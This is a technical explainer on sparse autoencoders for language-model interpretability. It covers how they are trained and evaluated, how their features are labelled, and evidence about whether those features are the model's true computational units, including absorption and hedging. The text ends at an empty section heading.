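# Sparse autoencoder features as units of model computation and as monitoring signals

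## What is a sparse autoencoder feature?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model. It represents each state as a short list of active units, called features, from a dictionary of thousands or millions, and then rebuilds the state from that list. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as legal language, bugs in code or the Golden Gate Bridge. This has made SAEs one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model computes its output.

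Some researchers want sparse autoencoder features to be the units in which a model computes. Others only need features to work as monitoring signals, for example by showing that the model is uncertain or about to give a wrong answer. A feature can be a good monitoring signal without being a unit of the model's computation, so success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the other.

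### Activations, neurons and directions

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a vector for each token, called an activation, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The activation that matters most here is the residual stream. It begins as a vector that represents the token alone. Each layer then adds the output of attention, which carries information between tokens, and the output of a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. Apart from some rescaling, the residual stream at any layer is therefore the starting vector plus everything the earlier components have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Later layers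 get their information about the text from this sum.

A neuron is one number in the inner layer of an MLP. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many do not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is polysemantic, and we can infer little about what the model is processing from the fact that it is active. There is even less reason to look for meaning in single coordinates of the residual stream, because one could rotate all the axes, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and have exactly the same model with entirely different coordinates. So if the residual stream has natural units, they are more likely to be directions, which are fixed patterns across many coordinates that can be present more or less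 strongly.

### Superposition

The superposition hypothesis is the best-known explanation for why a network would mix unrelated things in one neuron. According to this hypothesis, a model represents more variables than it has dimensions, where a variable is any quantity the model itself represents and uses. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. A model could give each variable one of these nearly orthogonal directions, and each neuron would then help represent many variables.

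Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks can store more variables than they have dimensions. They trained a network to represent five variables of differing importance in two dimensions. When all five variables were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones an axis each and dropped the rest. When each variable was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the variables in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

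This arrangement causes interference. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a variable present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along each of its neighbours. When variables are sparse, they are rarely present together, so these false readings stay small and isolated, and a nonlinear step can filter them out. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) summarises the scheme as a chain of inequalities, with far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than possible patterns of active features. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and polysemantic neurons can also arise without it.

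Sparsity also makes it possible to undo the mixing. It is generally impossible to recover a long vector from a shorter one computed from it, because many long vectors would produce the same short one. But recovery is often possible if the long vector is known to be almost entirely zeros, a result from compressed sensing. An SAE is an attempt at this kind of recovery when the directions are also unknown.

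### Encoding, decoding and the training loss

An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a strength for every feature; the decoder turns the strengths back into an activation:

f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Here x has n numbers and f has M, with M usually much larger than n. E and D are matrices, b and c are constant offsets, and σ is a function that sets most of the strengths to zero and leaves none of them negative. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. The reconstruction x̂ is c plus the sum of every active feature's direction multiplied by its strength. A feature in this sense is one learned unit of the SAE, and the definition doesn't guarantee that it matches an underlying variable of the model. To distinguish the two, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) call the learned units "latents" in *Gemma Scope* and reserve "feature" for what the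 model represents. Most other authors use "feature" for both.

Training adjusts E, D, b and c on millions or billions of activations so as to make a loss small. In the original form the loss is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of all feature strengths times a constant λ that the researcher picks. A higher λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The columns of D normally have length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without making anything sparser, by halving every strength and doubling the length of every column.

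Two design choices are relevant to whether features could be the model's own units. The encoder is deliberately weak, consisting of a single matrix multiplication and a simple cut-off. Bricken and colleagues worried that a stronger method might find features that the model itself cannot access, whereas an encoder built much like an MLP layer should be able to extract roughly what an MLP layer can. But the loss rewards features for reconstructing the activation and has no term for what the model does next, so only separate experiments can show whether later layers use the features.

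### Three ways to enforce sparsity

Ideally, the penalty would depend only on the number of active features, called L0, and not on their strength. But L0 changes in jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and ordinary gradient-based training can't use it. The L1 penalty is a workaround, used with the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Because L1 penalises the strength of features as well as their presence, it pushes the strengths of features that are present towards zero, a known defect called shrinkage.

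Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) drop the penalty in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Their TopK encoder keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher fixes L0 directly and avoids shrinkage. But a comma then gets as many features as a technical term. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens instead, so the number of features per token can vary around an average.

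A third approach, JumpReLU, gives each feature its own threshold. Values below the threshold become zero, and values above it pass through unchanged. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) argue that when a concept is absent from the text, the encoder's raw value for the matching feature is low but not always negative, so a plain ReLU lets false positives through. Lowering the offset b removes them, but also reduces every true positive by the same amount. A threshold removes them without reducing the true positives. JumpReLU SAEs train directly on an L0 penalty, despite the missing slope. A small change to a threshold usually makes no difference to any one activation, but over many activations it changes how often the feature is active. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this average effect from the values in a narrow window around the threshold.

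On Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK at equal sparsity, and often slightly better. BatchTopK later beat JumpReLU on the small model GPT-2, with mixed results on Gemma 2 2B. These differences are modest, and better reconstruction does not by itself mean truer features. Gao and colleagues note that a dictionary of unlimited size could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature each, by storing a separate entry for every activation, but it would reveal no structure.

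### A worked example

For example, an SAE for activations with two numbers might have three features, with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, as in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), then adds an offset of −0.5 to each feature and applies a ReLU. The decoder has no offset. Suppose the activation is (2, 0.3).

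For each feature, the encoder multiplies the activation by the feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, adds up the products, and then adds the offset:

- Feature 1: 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so it is active at 1.5.
- Feature 2: 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, which the ReLU turns into 0.
- Feature 3: −1.2 − 0.24 − 0.5 = −1.94, which also becomes 0.

The decoder returns 1.5 × (1, 0) = (1.5, 0). The reconstruction differs from the true activation by (0.5, 0.3), so the squared error is 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. The first component has fallen from 2 to 1.5 and the second from 0.3 to 0.

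The distortion comes from the L1 loss, not just from the offset chosen for this example. With λ = 1, the strengths (1.5, 0, 0) minimise the loss for this activation. They give a loss of 0.34 + 1.5 = 1.84, while the perfect reconstruction, with strengths (2, 0.3, 0), gives 0 + 2.3 = 2.3.

Without the offset, the raw values are 2, 0.3 and −1.44. A TopK encoder with k = 1 keeps only the 2, as does a JumpReLU encoder with a threshold of 0.5. Both return (2, 0), with a squared error of 0.09, which removes the shrinkage but still omits the small component. With k = 2, the reconstruction is perfect but uses two features instead of one. Dropping the 0.3 is right if it was noise, but it loses important information if a later layer depends on it. We can't distinguish these cases from the reconstruction error alone.

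The example also shows three figures used to describe any SAE. The dictionary size, which is the total number of features, is 3. The L0, which is the number of features active on a token, is 1 here; published L0 figures are averages over many tokens. The reconstruction error is the missing (0.5, 0.3), which researchers usually report as a squared length or as a fraction of the variance in the activations. Lieberum and colleagues add a more informative measure. They replace the real activation with the reconstruction and record how much worse the model then predicts the next token.

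### How features get their labels

Training produces directions and strengths but does not name the features. To name a feature, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the feature is most active, and look for what those passages have in common. Nobody can do this by hand for millions of features, so a language model does it. Cunningham and colleagues used a procedure from earlier work on neurons, in which a language model reads passages that activate the feature and writes a short description. The language model then uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on each token of new passages. The description's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

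Some of the scores are low. Among the first five features in one of their dictionaries, the one labelled as responding to the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than no description. On average, the features still scored well above neurons and other alternatives in the early layers, but the advantage had almost disappeared by the last layer.

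A feature can also be labeled by the words it might make the model more likely to produce. To find them, researchers multiply the feature's direction by the vectors the model uses to produce words, then list the words whose scores increase most. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows a feature whose list includes "food", "Foods", "consumer" and "products", while the passage that activates it most is about heating starch. The two can differ because the word list indicates what the feature may do to the output, while the passage shows when the feature is active.

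A label based on a feature's top-activating texts describes its strongest activations, but weaker ones can be about something else. The label may also be too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" scored highly, although the feature is inactive on most uses of the word. The label also gives no evidence that the model uses the feature, or uses it in the way the label suggests.

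### Interventions and measurements

To find out what a feature does, researchers change it and watch the output. One way is to ablate the feature, which means setting it to zero. In the worked example, ablating feature 1 while keeping the reconstruction error subtracts 1.5 × (1, 0) from the activation and leaves (0.5, 0.3). When Cunningham and colleagues ablated a feature that was active only on apostrophes, the prediction of the letter "s" fell most, as one would expect if the model used the feature to complete words like "let's".

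Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations, or holding a feature at a chosen strength, to change the model's behaviour. In the best-known case, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024) held a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its normal maximum, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This shows that the direction can influence the output, but it is weaker evidence about what the feature does at normal strengths.

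The standard alternative to an SAE feature is the linear probe, a classifier trained on raw activations with labelled examples. It learns one weight per coordinate and uses the weighted sum to predict, for instance, whether a statement is true. Unlike a probe, an SAE can be trained without choosing a target concept in advance, but it may never produce a feature for the concept researchers care about.

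Comparing such signals requires two numbers, AUROC and output entropy. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if a score meant to flag wrong answers assigns 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three wrong answers and 0.5 and 0.2 to two right ones, it orders five of the six wrong-right pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.83. Output entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities are over the possible answers. With four options, it is 2 bits when all are equally likely and about 0.24 bits when one has 97% and the others have 1% each. Computing it requires no access to activations, so it is a natural baseline for any feature meant to show uncertainty.

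### From toy models to open suites

Neuroscientists used sparse codes in the 1990s to explain how the visual cortex responds to images. Machine learning researchers later trained SAEs on images, and the units came to represent things like edges, according to *Position* (2025). Researchers turned to language models after the work on toy models of superposition. In September 2023, Cunningham and colleagues published SAEs for two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. A month later, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic decomposed the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer into dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features, and studied one with 4,096 features closely. They left open whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact.

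It was unclear whether SAEs would work on a widely used model until May 2024, when Templeton and colleagues applied them to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many features were abstract. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responded to the bridge in several languages and in images, although the SAE was trained only on text. Another feature responded to errors in code, and artificially increasing its activation on correct code made the model produce a false error message. For 82% of a sample of features, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so most features were not simply copies of those neurons.

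In the same work, about 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never became active on a sample of ten million tokens. The model could list every London borough, yet the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, reported the following month that better training had reduced the share of dead features to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4.

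Outsiders could not repeat or extend these experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 because both models were closed, but open suites of SAEs later let them do similar work on other models. Gemma Scope, released by Google DeepMind in August 2024, covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and some layers of the 27B version, with more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs and over 30 million features in its main release. Training it took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3, which helps to explain why few academic groups had built anything similar. In October 2024, *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) added 256 SAEs of a modified TopK type for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, with dictionaries of about 32,000 and 128,000 features.

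Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025 and covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe dictionaries of about 16,000 to 1 million features, with targets of 10 to 150 active features per token. Google DeepMind's release announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports over a trillion trained parameters in total. The suite also contains transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. For a few of the SAEs, McDougall and colleagues added a short second training phase that optimizes the features to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations.

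## How much of a model's computation do the features capture?

SAE features would have to pass four tests to count as the units in which a model computes:

- Together, the active features carry the information the model needs to produce its output.
- The features do not depend on arbitrary choices in training the SAE, such as its size or its random starting point.
- Changing a feature has the effect on the output that its label predicts.
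- Later layers read the features themselves, and not some other quantity that tends to vary with them.

To explain a model's computation, features must carry the information the model uses. If they leave out much of it, they can describe only part of the computation, however convincing their labels are. But carrying the information is far from sufficient, because the raw coordinates of an activation carry all of it without explaining anything.

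### The substitution experiment

As the worked example showed, the size of the reconstruction error does not reveal whether the missing part matters to later layers. To find out, researchers make the model run on the reconstruction:

1. They run the model on some text and record its prediction loss. This is the average of −log p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.
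2. They run the model on the same text again, but at one layer they pass each activation x through the SAE and put the reconstruction x̂ in its place.
3. They let the remaining layers process x̂ with their usual weights, and record the new loss.
4. They subtract the first loss from the second.

The loss is in bits when the logarithms are base 2, so a token that the model gave a probability of one quarter has a loss of 2 bits. If the features captured everything that later layers use, the loss would not rise.

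The substituted model can match the original model's loss and still distribute probability differently among the other tokens, because the loss depends only on the probability of the token that came next. Gao and colleagues also measured the KL divergence, which compares the two models' probabilities for every possible token. The experiment is also limited because it usually involves only one layer. Following a computation through features at several layers requires a substitution at each of them, and the errors can accumulate.

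### Why "loss recovered" flatters an SAE

A rise of 0.4 bits is hard to interpret without a comparison. Many papers compare it with the damage from deleting the activation altogether:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_clean)

L_clean is the loss of the intact model, L_SAE is the loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and L_zero is the loss when zeros replace it. A score of 100% means that using the reconstruction doesn't increase the loss. But zeroing the residual stream erases everything the model has computed about the text up to that layer, which makes L_zero so high that even a bad reconstruction gets a good score.

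Suppose a model has a loss of 3 bits. Replacing some of its activations with zeros raises the loss to 15 bits, while replacing them with an SAE's reconstructions raises it to 3.4. The SAE recovers 11.6 of the 12 bits that the zeros added, or 97%. Now suppose that, for models of this kind, ten times as much training compute lowers the loss by 0.4 bits. The model with the SAE is only as good as one trained with a tenth of the compute. On the same scale, a model trained with a hundredth of the compute would score 93%, and one trained with a thousandth would still score 90%.

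Gao and colleagues' 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4 scored 98.2% against the zero baseline, but with the SAE in place, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with only 10% of its pretraining compute. They proposed this compute equivalent as the more natural measure. An informal 2024 estimate put most SAEs of the time at between a tenth and a hundredth of the original compute, or worse.

The compute equivalent also has drawbacks. It requires a family of similar models of different sizes, to establish what loss models reach with a given amount of compute. And two models with the same loss can have different abilities, so "10% of GPT-4" describes average prediction quality, but not which abilities the model kept.

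More recent work often reports other measures, which makes progress since 2024 hard to judge. McDougall and colleagues report the raw rise in loss for Gemma Scope 2. It was consistently higher for SAEs on the residual stream than for those on attention or MLP outputs, although the share of variance left unexplained was similar. This is plausible because an MLP's output is only one contribution to the residual stream, and damage to it leaves the others intact. McDougall and colleagues list how much SAEs miss, and how much this matters in practice, as an open problem. The training section of *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a suite of SAEs for seven of Alibaba's Qwen models, lists dictionary sizes and numbers of active features but no substitution loss. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) still uses the zero baseline but also reports the raw rise in loss.

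### A certificate of faithfulness

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, propose a formal criterion for when SAE reconstructions are good enough to substitute for a model's activations. They derive an upper bound on the original model's average loss over all text of a given kind, and they calculate it using the model that runs on SAE reconstructions. Poor reconstructions make the bound too high to be useful, so a low bound certifies that the SAE preserves some of the model's ability to predict text.

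They first run the SAE on calibration text and collect every feature that becomes active into a pool. On separate text they then measure three quantities. R is the loss of the model when it runs on reconstructions that use only the pool. The gap ε is the average absolute difference in loss between the original model and the model with the SAE. The mismatch rate η is the share of samples that need a feature from outside the pool. Leaving aside sampling error,

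original loss ≤ R + ε + Δη

where Δ is the largest difference in loss that any sample could produce. The last term assumes the worst whenever the pool lacks a feature. Further terms allow for sampling error and shrink in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of samples.

The proof assumes that the model, the SAE and the pool are fixed before the evaluation, and that the samples are drawn independently from the kind of text the certificate covers. It also requires a loss with an upper limit, so Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal mix the model's probabilities equally with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. They call a certificate informative if the bound is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly. The certificate does not use the labels or effects of individual features.

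They tested SAEs for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on 32-token sequences of English web text. For all three, about 2,000 to 5,000 samples were enough for an informative certificate at 95% confidence, even in a stricter version whose sampling margin covers every possible pool of the same size. For layer 30 of Llama, R was 6.21 bits, ε was 0.92 and Δη was about 0.05, which add up to 7.17. With 10,000 samples, the allowance for sampling error raised the basic bound to 7.92 bits, well below the 16.97 bits of uniform guessing.

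This is a lenient standard. R is roughly the original loss plus the gap, so the bound is roughly the original loss plus twice the gap. Llama's original loss was 5.29 bits, which means that an SAE could raise it by more than 5 bits and still pass, given enough samples and a small mismatch rate. The results by layer make this concrete:

| Layer with SAE | Loss (bits) | Same top prediction as original | HellaSwag accuracy | Samples needed for strict certificate |
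|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.29 | 100% | 63.4% | – |
| 4 | 15.72 | 0.8% | 27.3% | Never |
| 8 | 15.15 | 0.0% | 25.2% | Never |
| 12 | 12.13 | 14.7% | 30.6% | Never |
| 16 | 10.72 | 18.1% | 40.3% | Never |
| 20 | 8.73 | 36.2% | 44.1% | 450,000 |
| 24 | 7.90 | 46.6% | 54.1% | 150,000 |
| 28 | 7.84 | 49.6% | 56.2% | 90,000 |
| 30 | 6.21 | 67.0% | 58.2% | 10,000 |

At layer 20, the SAE received a certificate even though the model's top prediction changed on nearly two thirds of tokens. At layers 4 to 16, no amount of data could have produced a certificate. With the SAE at layer 4 or 8, the model scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing on HellaSwag, where it must choose the most sensible of four endings to a passage.

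The Llama SAEs normally use 192 features per token, but Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal allowed only 64 in order to treat all three models alike. Some of the damage must come from this restriction, so we can't conclude that SAEs capture almost nothing in Llama's early layers. In GPT-2 Small, the choice of layer made much less difference to the basic certificate.

They also checked whether the early layers did badly because the reconstructions were worse or because later layers magnified the errors. They ran the substituted activation forward one layer at a time and compared the model's provisional predictions after each layer with the original model's. Both explanations were partly right. Reconstructions in late layers started closer to the original activations and their errors grew little, while errors from layers 4 and 8 grew sharply within one or two layers.

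### What the reconstruction leaves out

The part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct might be harmless noise, rare features that a larger SAE would find, or something the model uses that an SAE cannot express as a short list of directions.

Larger dictionaries alone may not eliminate the error. Gao and colleagues found that a formula for how error falls with dictionary size fitted much better with a constant term, which represents error that remains however large the dictionary becomes. They suggested that unstructured noise in the activations could account for this remaining error.

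Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this remainder in Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each SAE, they fitted a linear map that predicts the error vector from the original activation. For example, if an SAE always reconstructed an activation (x₁, x₂) as (x₁, 0), its error would be (0, x₂), which a linear map could predict perfectly. A predictable error suggests that the SAE consistently neglects certain directions.

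The errors were surprisingly predictable. Depending on the SAE, a linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector. The squared length of the error was easier to predict, with 70% to 95% of its variance explained. Larger SAEs also made large errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the part of the SAE error that a linear map could not predict stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew, as long as the number of active features per token was fixed. Larger dictionaries reduced only the predictable part. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on the two parts separately, the SAE for the unpredictable part reconstructed its target less well and found features that were harder to interpret. They infer that this part contains fewer undiscovered features. If the trend continues, wider SAEs of the same kind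 will not remove the unpredictable part.

The unpredictable part of the SAE error is probably not entirely noise, because leaving it out raised the model's loss in proportion to its size, as leaving out the predictable part did. Removing noise that the model ignores should have done little harm. But this evidence is indirect, since a model can also malfunction because an activation is unusual. Engels and colleagues recount an earlier dispute on this point. Gurnee found in 2024 that SAE errors damage predictions more than random changes of the same length do. Heimersheim and Mendel, and Lee and Heimersheim, then found that the difference disappears if the random change points from one real activation towards another, so SAE errors are about as harmful as ordinary differences between activations.

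### Variables that need several dimensions

An SAE assumes that each variable has one direction and is present more or less strongly. Some variables do not fit this description. Engels had previously found, with other collaborators, that the open models Mistral and Llama contain circular representations. Days of the week are the standard example. Suppose a model represents day k, numbered from 0 to 6, as the point

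(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

The days then lie on a circle in the order of the week, and moving forward three days is a rotation by three sevenths of a turn. The variable is the angle, which takes two dimensions to represent.

An SAE could give each day its own feature, with a direction pointing to that day's place on the circle. It would reconstruct every day perfectly with one active feature, each feature would have an accurate label, and the substitution experiment would show no error. Yet the list of features would not show that Monday is next to Tuesday, which is what makes the rotation useful. One could recover that only by comparing the directions of the seven features. Ablating the Monday feature would also move the activation to the centre of the circle, which does not represent any day.

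An SAE can reconstruct a circular variable without error, so low reconstruction error does not show that its features are the right units. *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice* (2025) suggests looking for such variables by clustering SAE features, or by training a dictionary of small groups in which few groups are active at once but several dimensions within a group can be active together. It is unclear how common these variables are in large models. Quite possibly, most variables have a single direction and a minority do not.

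### Good reconstructions from the wrong features

Researchers can test whether an SAE finds the true variables by training it on artificial data built from variables they chose. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated vectors of 100 numbers, each the sum of about 20 active directions out of 3,200. They trained four types of SAE on these vectors, with the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

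When all 3,200 true directions were equally common, three of the four SAE types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK found 3, counting a direction as found if a feature had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. TopK found 99.9%. In a more realistic version, where some directions were far more common than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the directions and the others found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. An SAE can evidently reconstruct data well by combining directions that did not generate it. Real activations may be easier or harder than random directions in 100 dimensions, so these percentages do not carry over to language models.

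On real activations, where the true variables are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that had some parameters fixed at random values. On Gemma 2 2B, the partly random SAEs came close to the ordinary ones in explained variance (0.79 against 0.85) and automated label scores (0.87 against 0.90). They also did nearly as well at detecting known concepts with a few features and at making targeted edits to the model's knowledge.

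However, the baseline that came closest to the trained SAEs in reconstruction was only partly random. Each feature's direction could move during training as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at or above 0.8. A direction at that limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a target orthogonal to the starting point, so the features could still learn a good deal. The comparison is strong evidence that the usual scores don't prove an SAE has found the model's variables, but weaker evidence that trained features are no better than random ones.

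### Features from models with random weights

A related experiment randomises the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. As a control, they replaced each token's starting vector in a trained model with new random noise, so that a repeated token had a different vector each time it appeared.

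Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, then wrote descriptions of 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE. To score a description, it classified whether the tokens marked in a passage were those on which the feature was active. For Pythia-6.9B, the AUROC was similar for the trained and random models and close to chance for the control. Among the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones.

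How can a model that has learned nothing have interpretable features? One explanation is that the text already has a sparse structure, which random weights preserve. Suppose that the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of facts about the text and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the sparse list z is the same, and an SAE may be able to find it. For example, one entry in z could indicate that the token is *dog*. Heap and colleagues also found in toy experiments that a random MLP can make its input look sparser than it was. They did not determine which effect matters more in transformers.

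A feature with a good label may therefore reflect the text rather than anything the model learned. This does not imply that most features in trained models are like that, and Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that they are. They found that features in random models tended to be active on one or a few particular tokens at every layer, while features in trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, as one would expect if the model were building more abstract variables. The average label score does not show this difference, because a feature for a single word is easy to describe.

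The experiment doesn't undermine the substitution test either. A random model predicts text very badly with or without an SAE, so the reconstruction has no performance to preserve.

Later comparisons support a moderate reading. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, compared SAEs from a trained and a random Pythia-1B. Label scores were only slightly higher for the trained model, but its SAEs were clearly better on most tests that use labelled concepts. The random model's SAEs did better on one of these tests, which checks whether ablating features disrupts a classifier for one concept and spares the others. Even where the results favour the trained model, scores are hard to compare between the two, because ordinary linear probes also do worse on random models. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) repeated the comparison on GPT-2 and again found high label scores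 for a random model, but the random model's features did not reappear when the SAE was retrained from a different random start.

The gap between trained and random models also depends on the type of data. Heap and colleagues point to earlier work by Karvonen and colleagues on transformers trained on chess games, where SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Unlike a word, which is already a separate item in the input, a knight fork (one knight attacking two pieces at once) depends on the positions of several pieces, so there is no particular reason to expect a random network to represent it as a direction.

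## Do different sparse autoencoders find the same features?

SAEs only partly pass the second test, which is that features should not depend on arbitrary training choices. Their features vary with dictionary size, the number of features allowed per token and the random initialization, although a sizeable core of features recurs.

### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, one broad feature of a small SAE becomes several narrow ones in a larger SAE. Bricken and colleagues described a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, that became three features in a larger SAE, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text.

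Feature splitting can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a Gemma Scope SAE with one feature for words that start with a capital L and another for those that start with a lowercase l. Anyone who wants all the words that start with L can combine the two.

Feature absorption, which the sparsity penalty encourages, is a more serious kind of splitting because it leaves gaps in the broad feature. For example, a "starts with S" feature may be active on nearly every word that starts with S but not on "snake", because a separate snake feature already represents the first letter.

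Suppose a model represents "starts with S" with a direction s and the word "snake" with a direction w, both of length 1 and perpendicular. The activation is s for most words that start with S, and s + w for "snake". An SAE with one feature for each direction needs both features at strength 1 to reconstruct "snake", so the L1 penalty is 2λ.

It is cheaper to give the snake feature the combined direction s + w and to switch off the first feature on that word. The encoder can do this by using s − w for the first feature:

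- On other words that start with S, the raw value is s · (s − w) = 1, so the feature is active as before.
- On "snake", it is (s + w) · (s − w) = 1 − 1 = 0, so the feature is inactive.

The reconstruction is still perfect, but "snake" now takes one active feature instead of two. Decoder directions have length 1 and s + w has length √2, so the snake feature needs a strength of √2, and the penalty falls from 2λ to about 1.41λ. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but using one feature for "snake" frees one of its k places for something else. Chanin and colleagues prove that each partial step towards this arrangement also lowers the penalty. Their proof ignores the length constraint, but the penalty still falls with the constraint, by a smaller amount.

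Absorption depends on a hierarchy between features, such as every "snake" token also starting with S. In toy data with four independent variables, an SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one variable could occur only together with another, absorption appeared. A weaker form appeared even when the first variable occurred without the second 5% of the time.

The best-documented case in a language model concerns the word "short". A Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3 has a good "starts with S" feature, but on "short" that feature is inactive and a feature for the word itself is active instead. The "short" feature's component along the "starts with S" direction is only about a fifth of the main feature's, but the "short" feature is about five times as strong on this word, so it adds a similar amount along that direction. When Chanin and colleagues asked the model for the first letter of "short", ablating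 the "short" feature had by far the largest effect. The effect vanished when they removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction. The model therefore still represents and uses the first letter of "short", and only the SAE's description of it has a gap.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts a case only if the main feature is completely inactive and a single other feature clearly replaces it. Labels also don't show where a feature fails to activate, because they are based on passages where it is active.

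### Hedging in small dictionaries

Absorption gets worse in wider SAEs, but narrower ones have a different problem. When an SAE has too few features for all the variables, and some of the variables are correlated, a feature for one variable picks up part of another. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trace this to the reconstruction term of the loss.

One of their toy cases shows why. An SAE can learn only one feature, but the data contain a parent variable with direction (1, 0) and a child variable with direction (0, 1). The parent occurs alone 30% of the time and with the child 10% of the time. A feature that points exactly along the parent misses the child whenever it occurs, so its average squared error is 0.10. The best single direction is about (0.96, 0.29), which lowers the error to 0.07. The SAE therefore reconstructs the data better with a mixed feature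 that matches neither variable. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, because the mixed feature is active no more often than the pure one.

To look for hedging in real SAEs, the three researchers added 64 features to SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and continued training. If an old feature contained part of a variable that now had its own feature, the old feature's direction should shift along the new feature's direction. The shift was larger than chance would explain at every dictionary size from 128 to 65,536, though it was much smaller in the larger dictionaries.

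The features an SAE learns also depend on its L0, the number of features active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) reports that an SAE with the wrong L0 learns wrong features, whose directions become correlated with each other. This is a problem because researchers usually choose L0 to balance readability against reconstruction, and nobody knows the right value for a language model.

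### Stitching SAEs together

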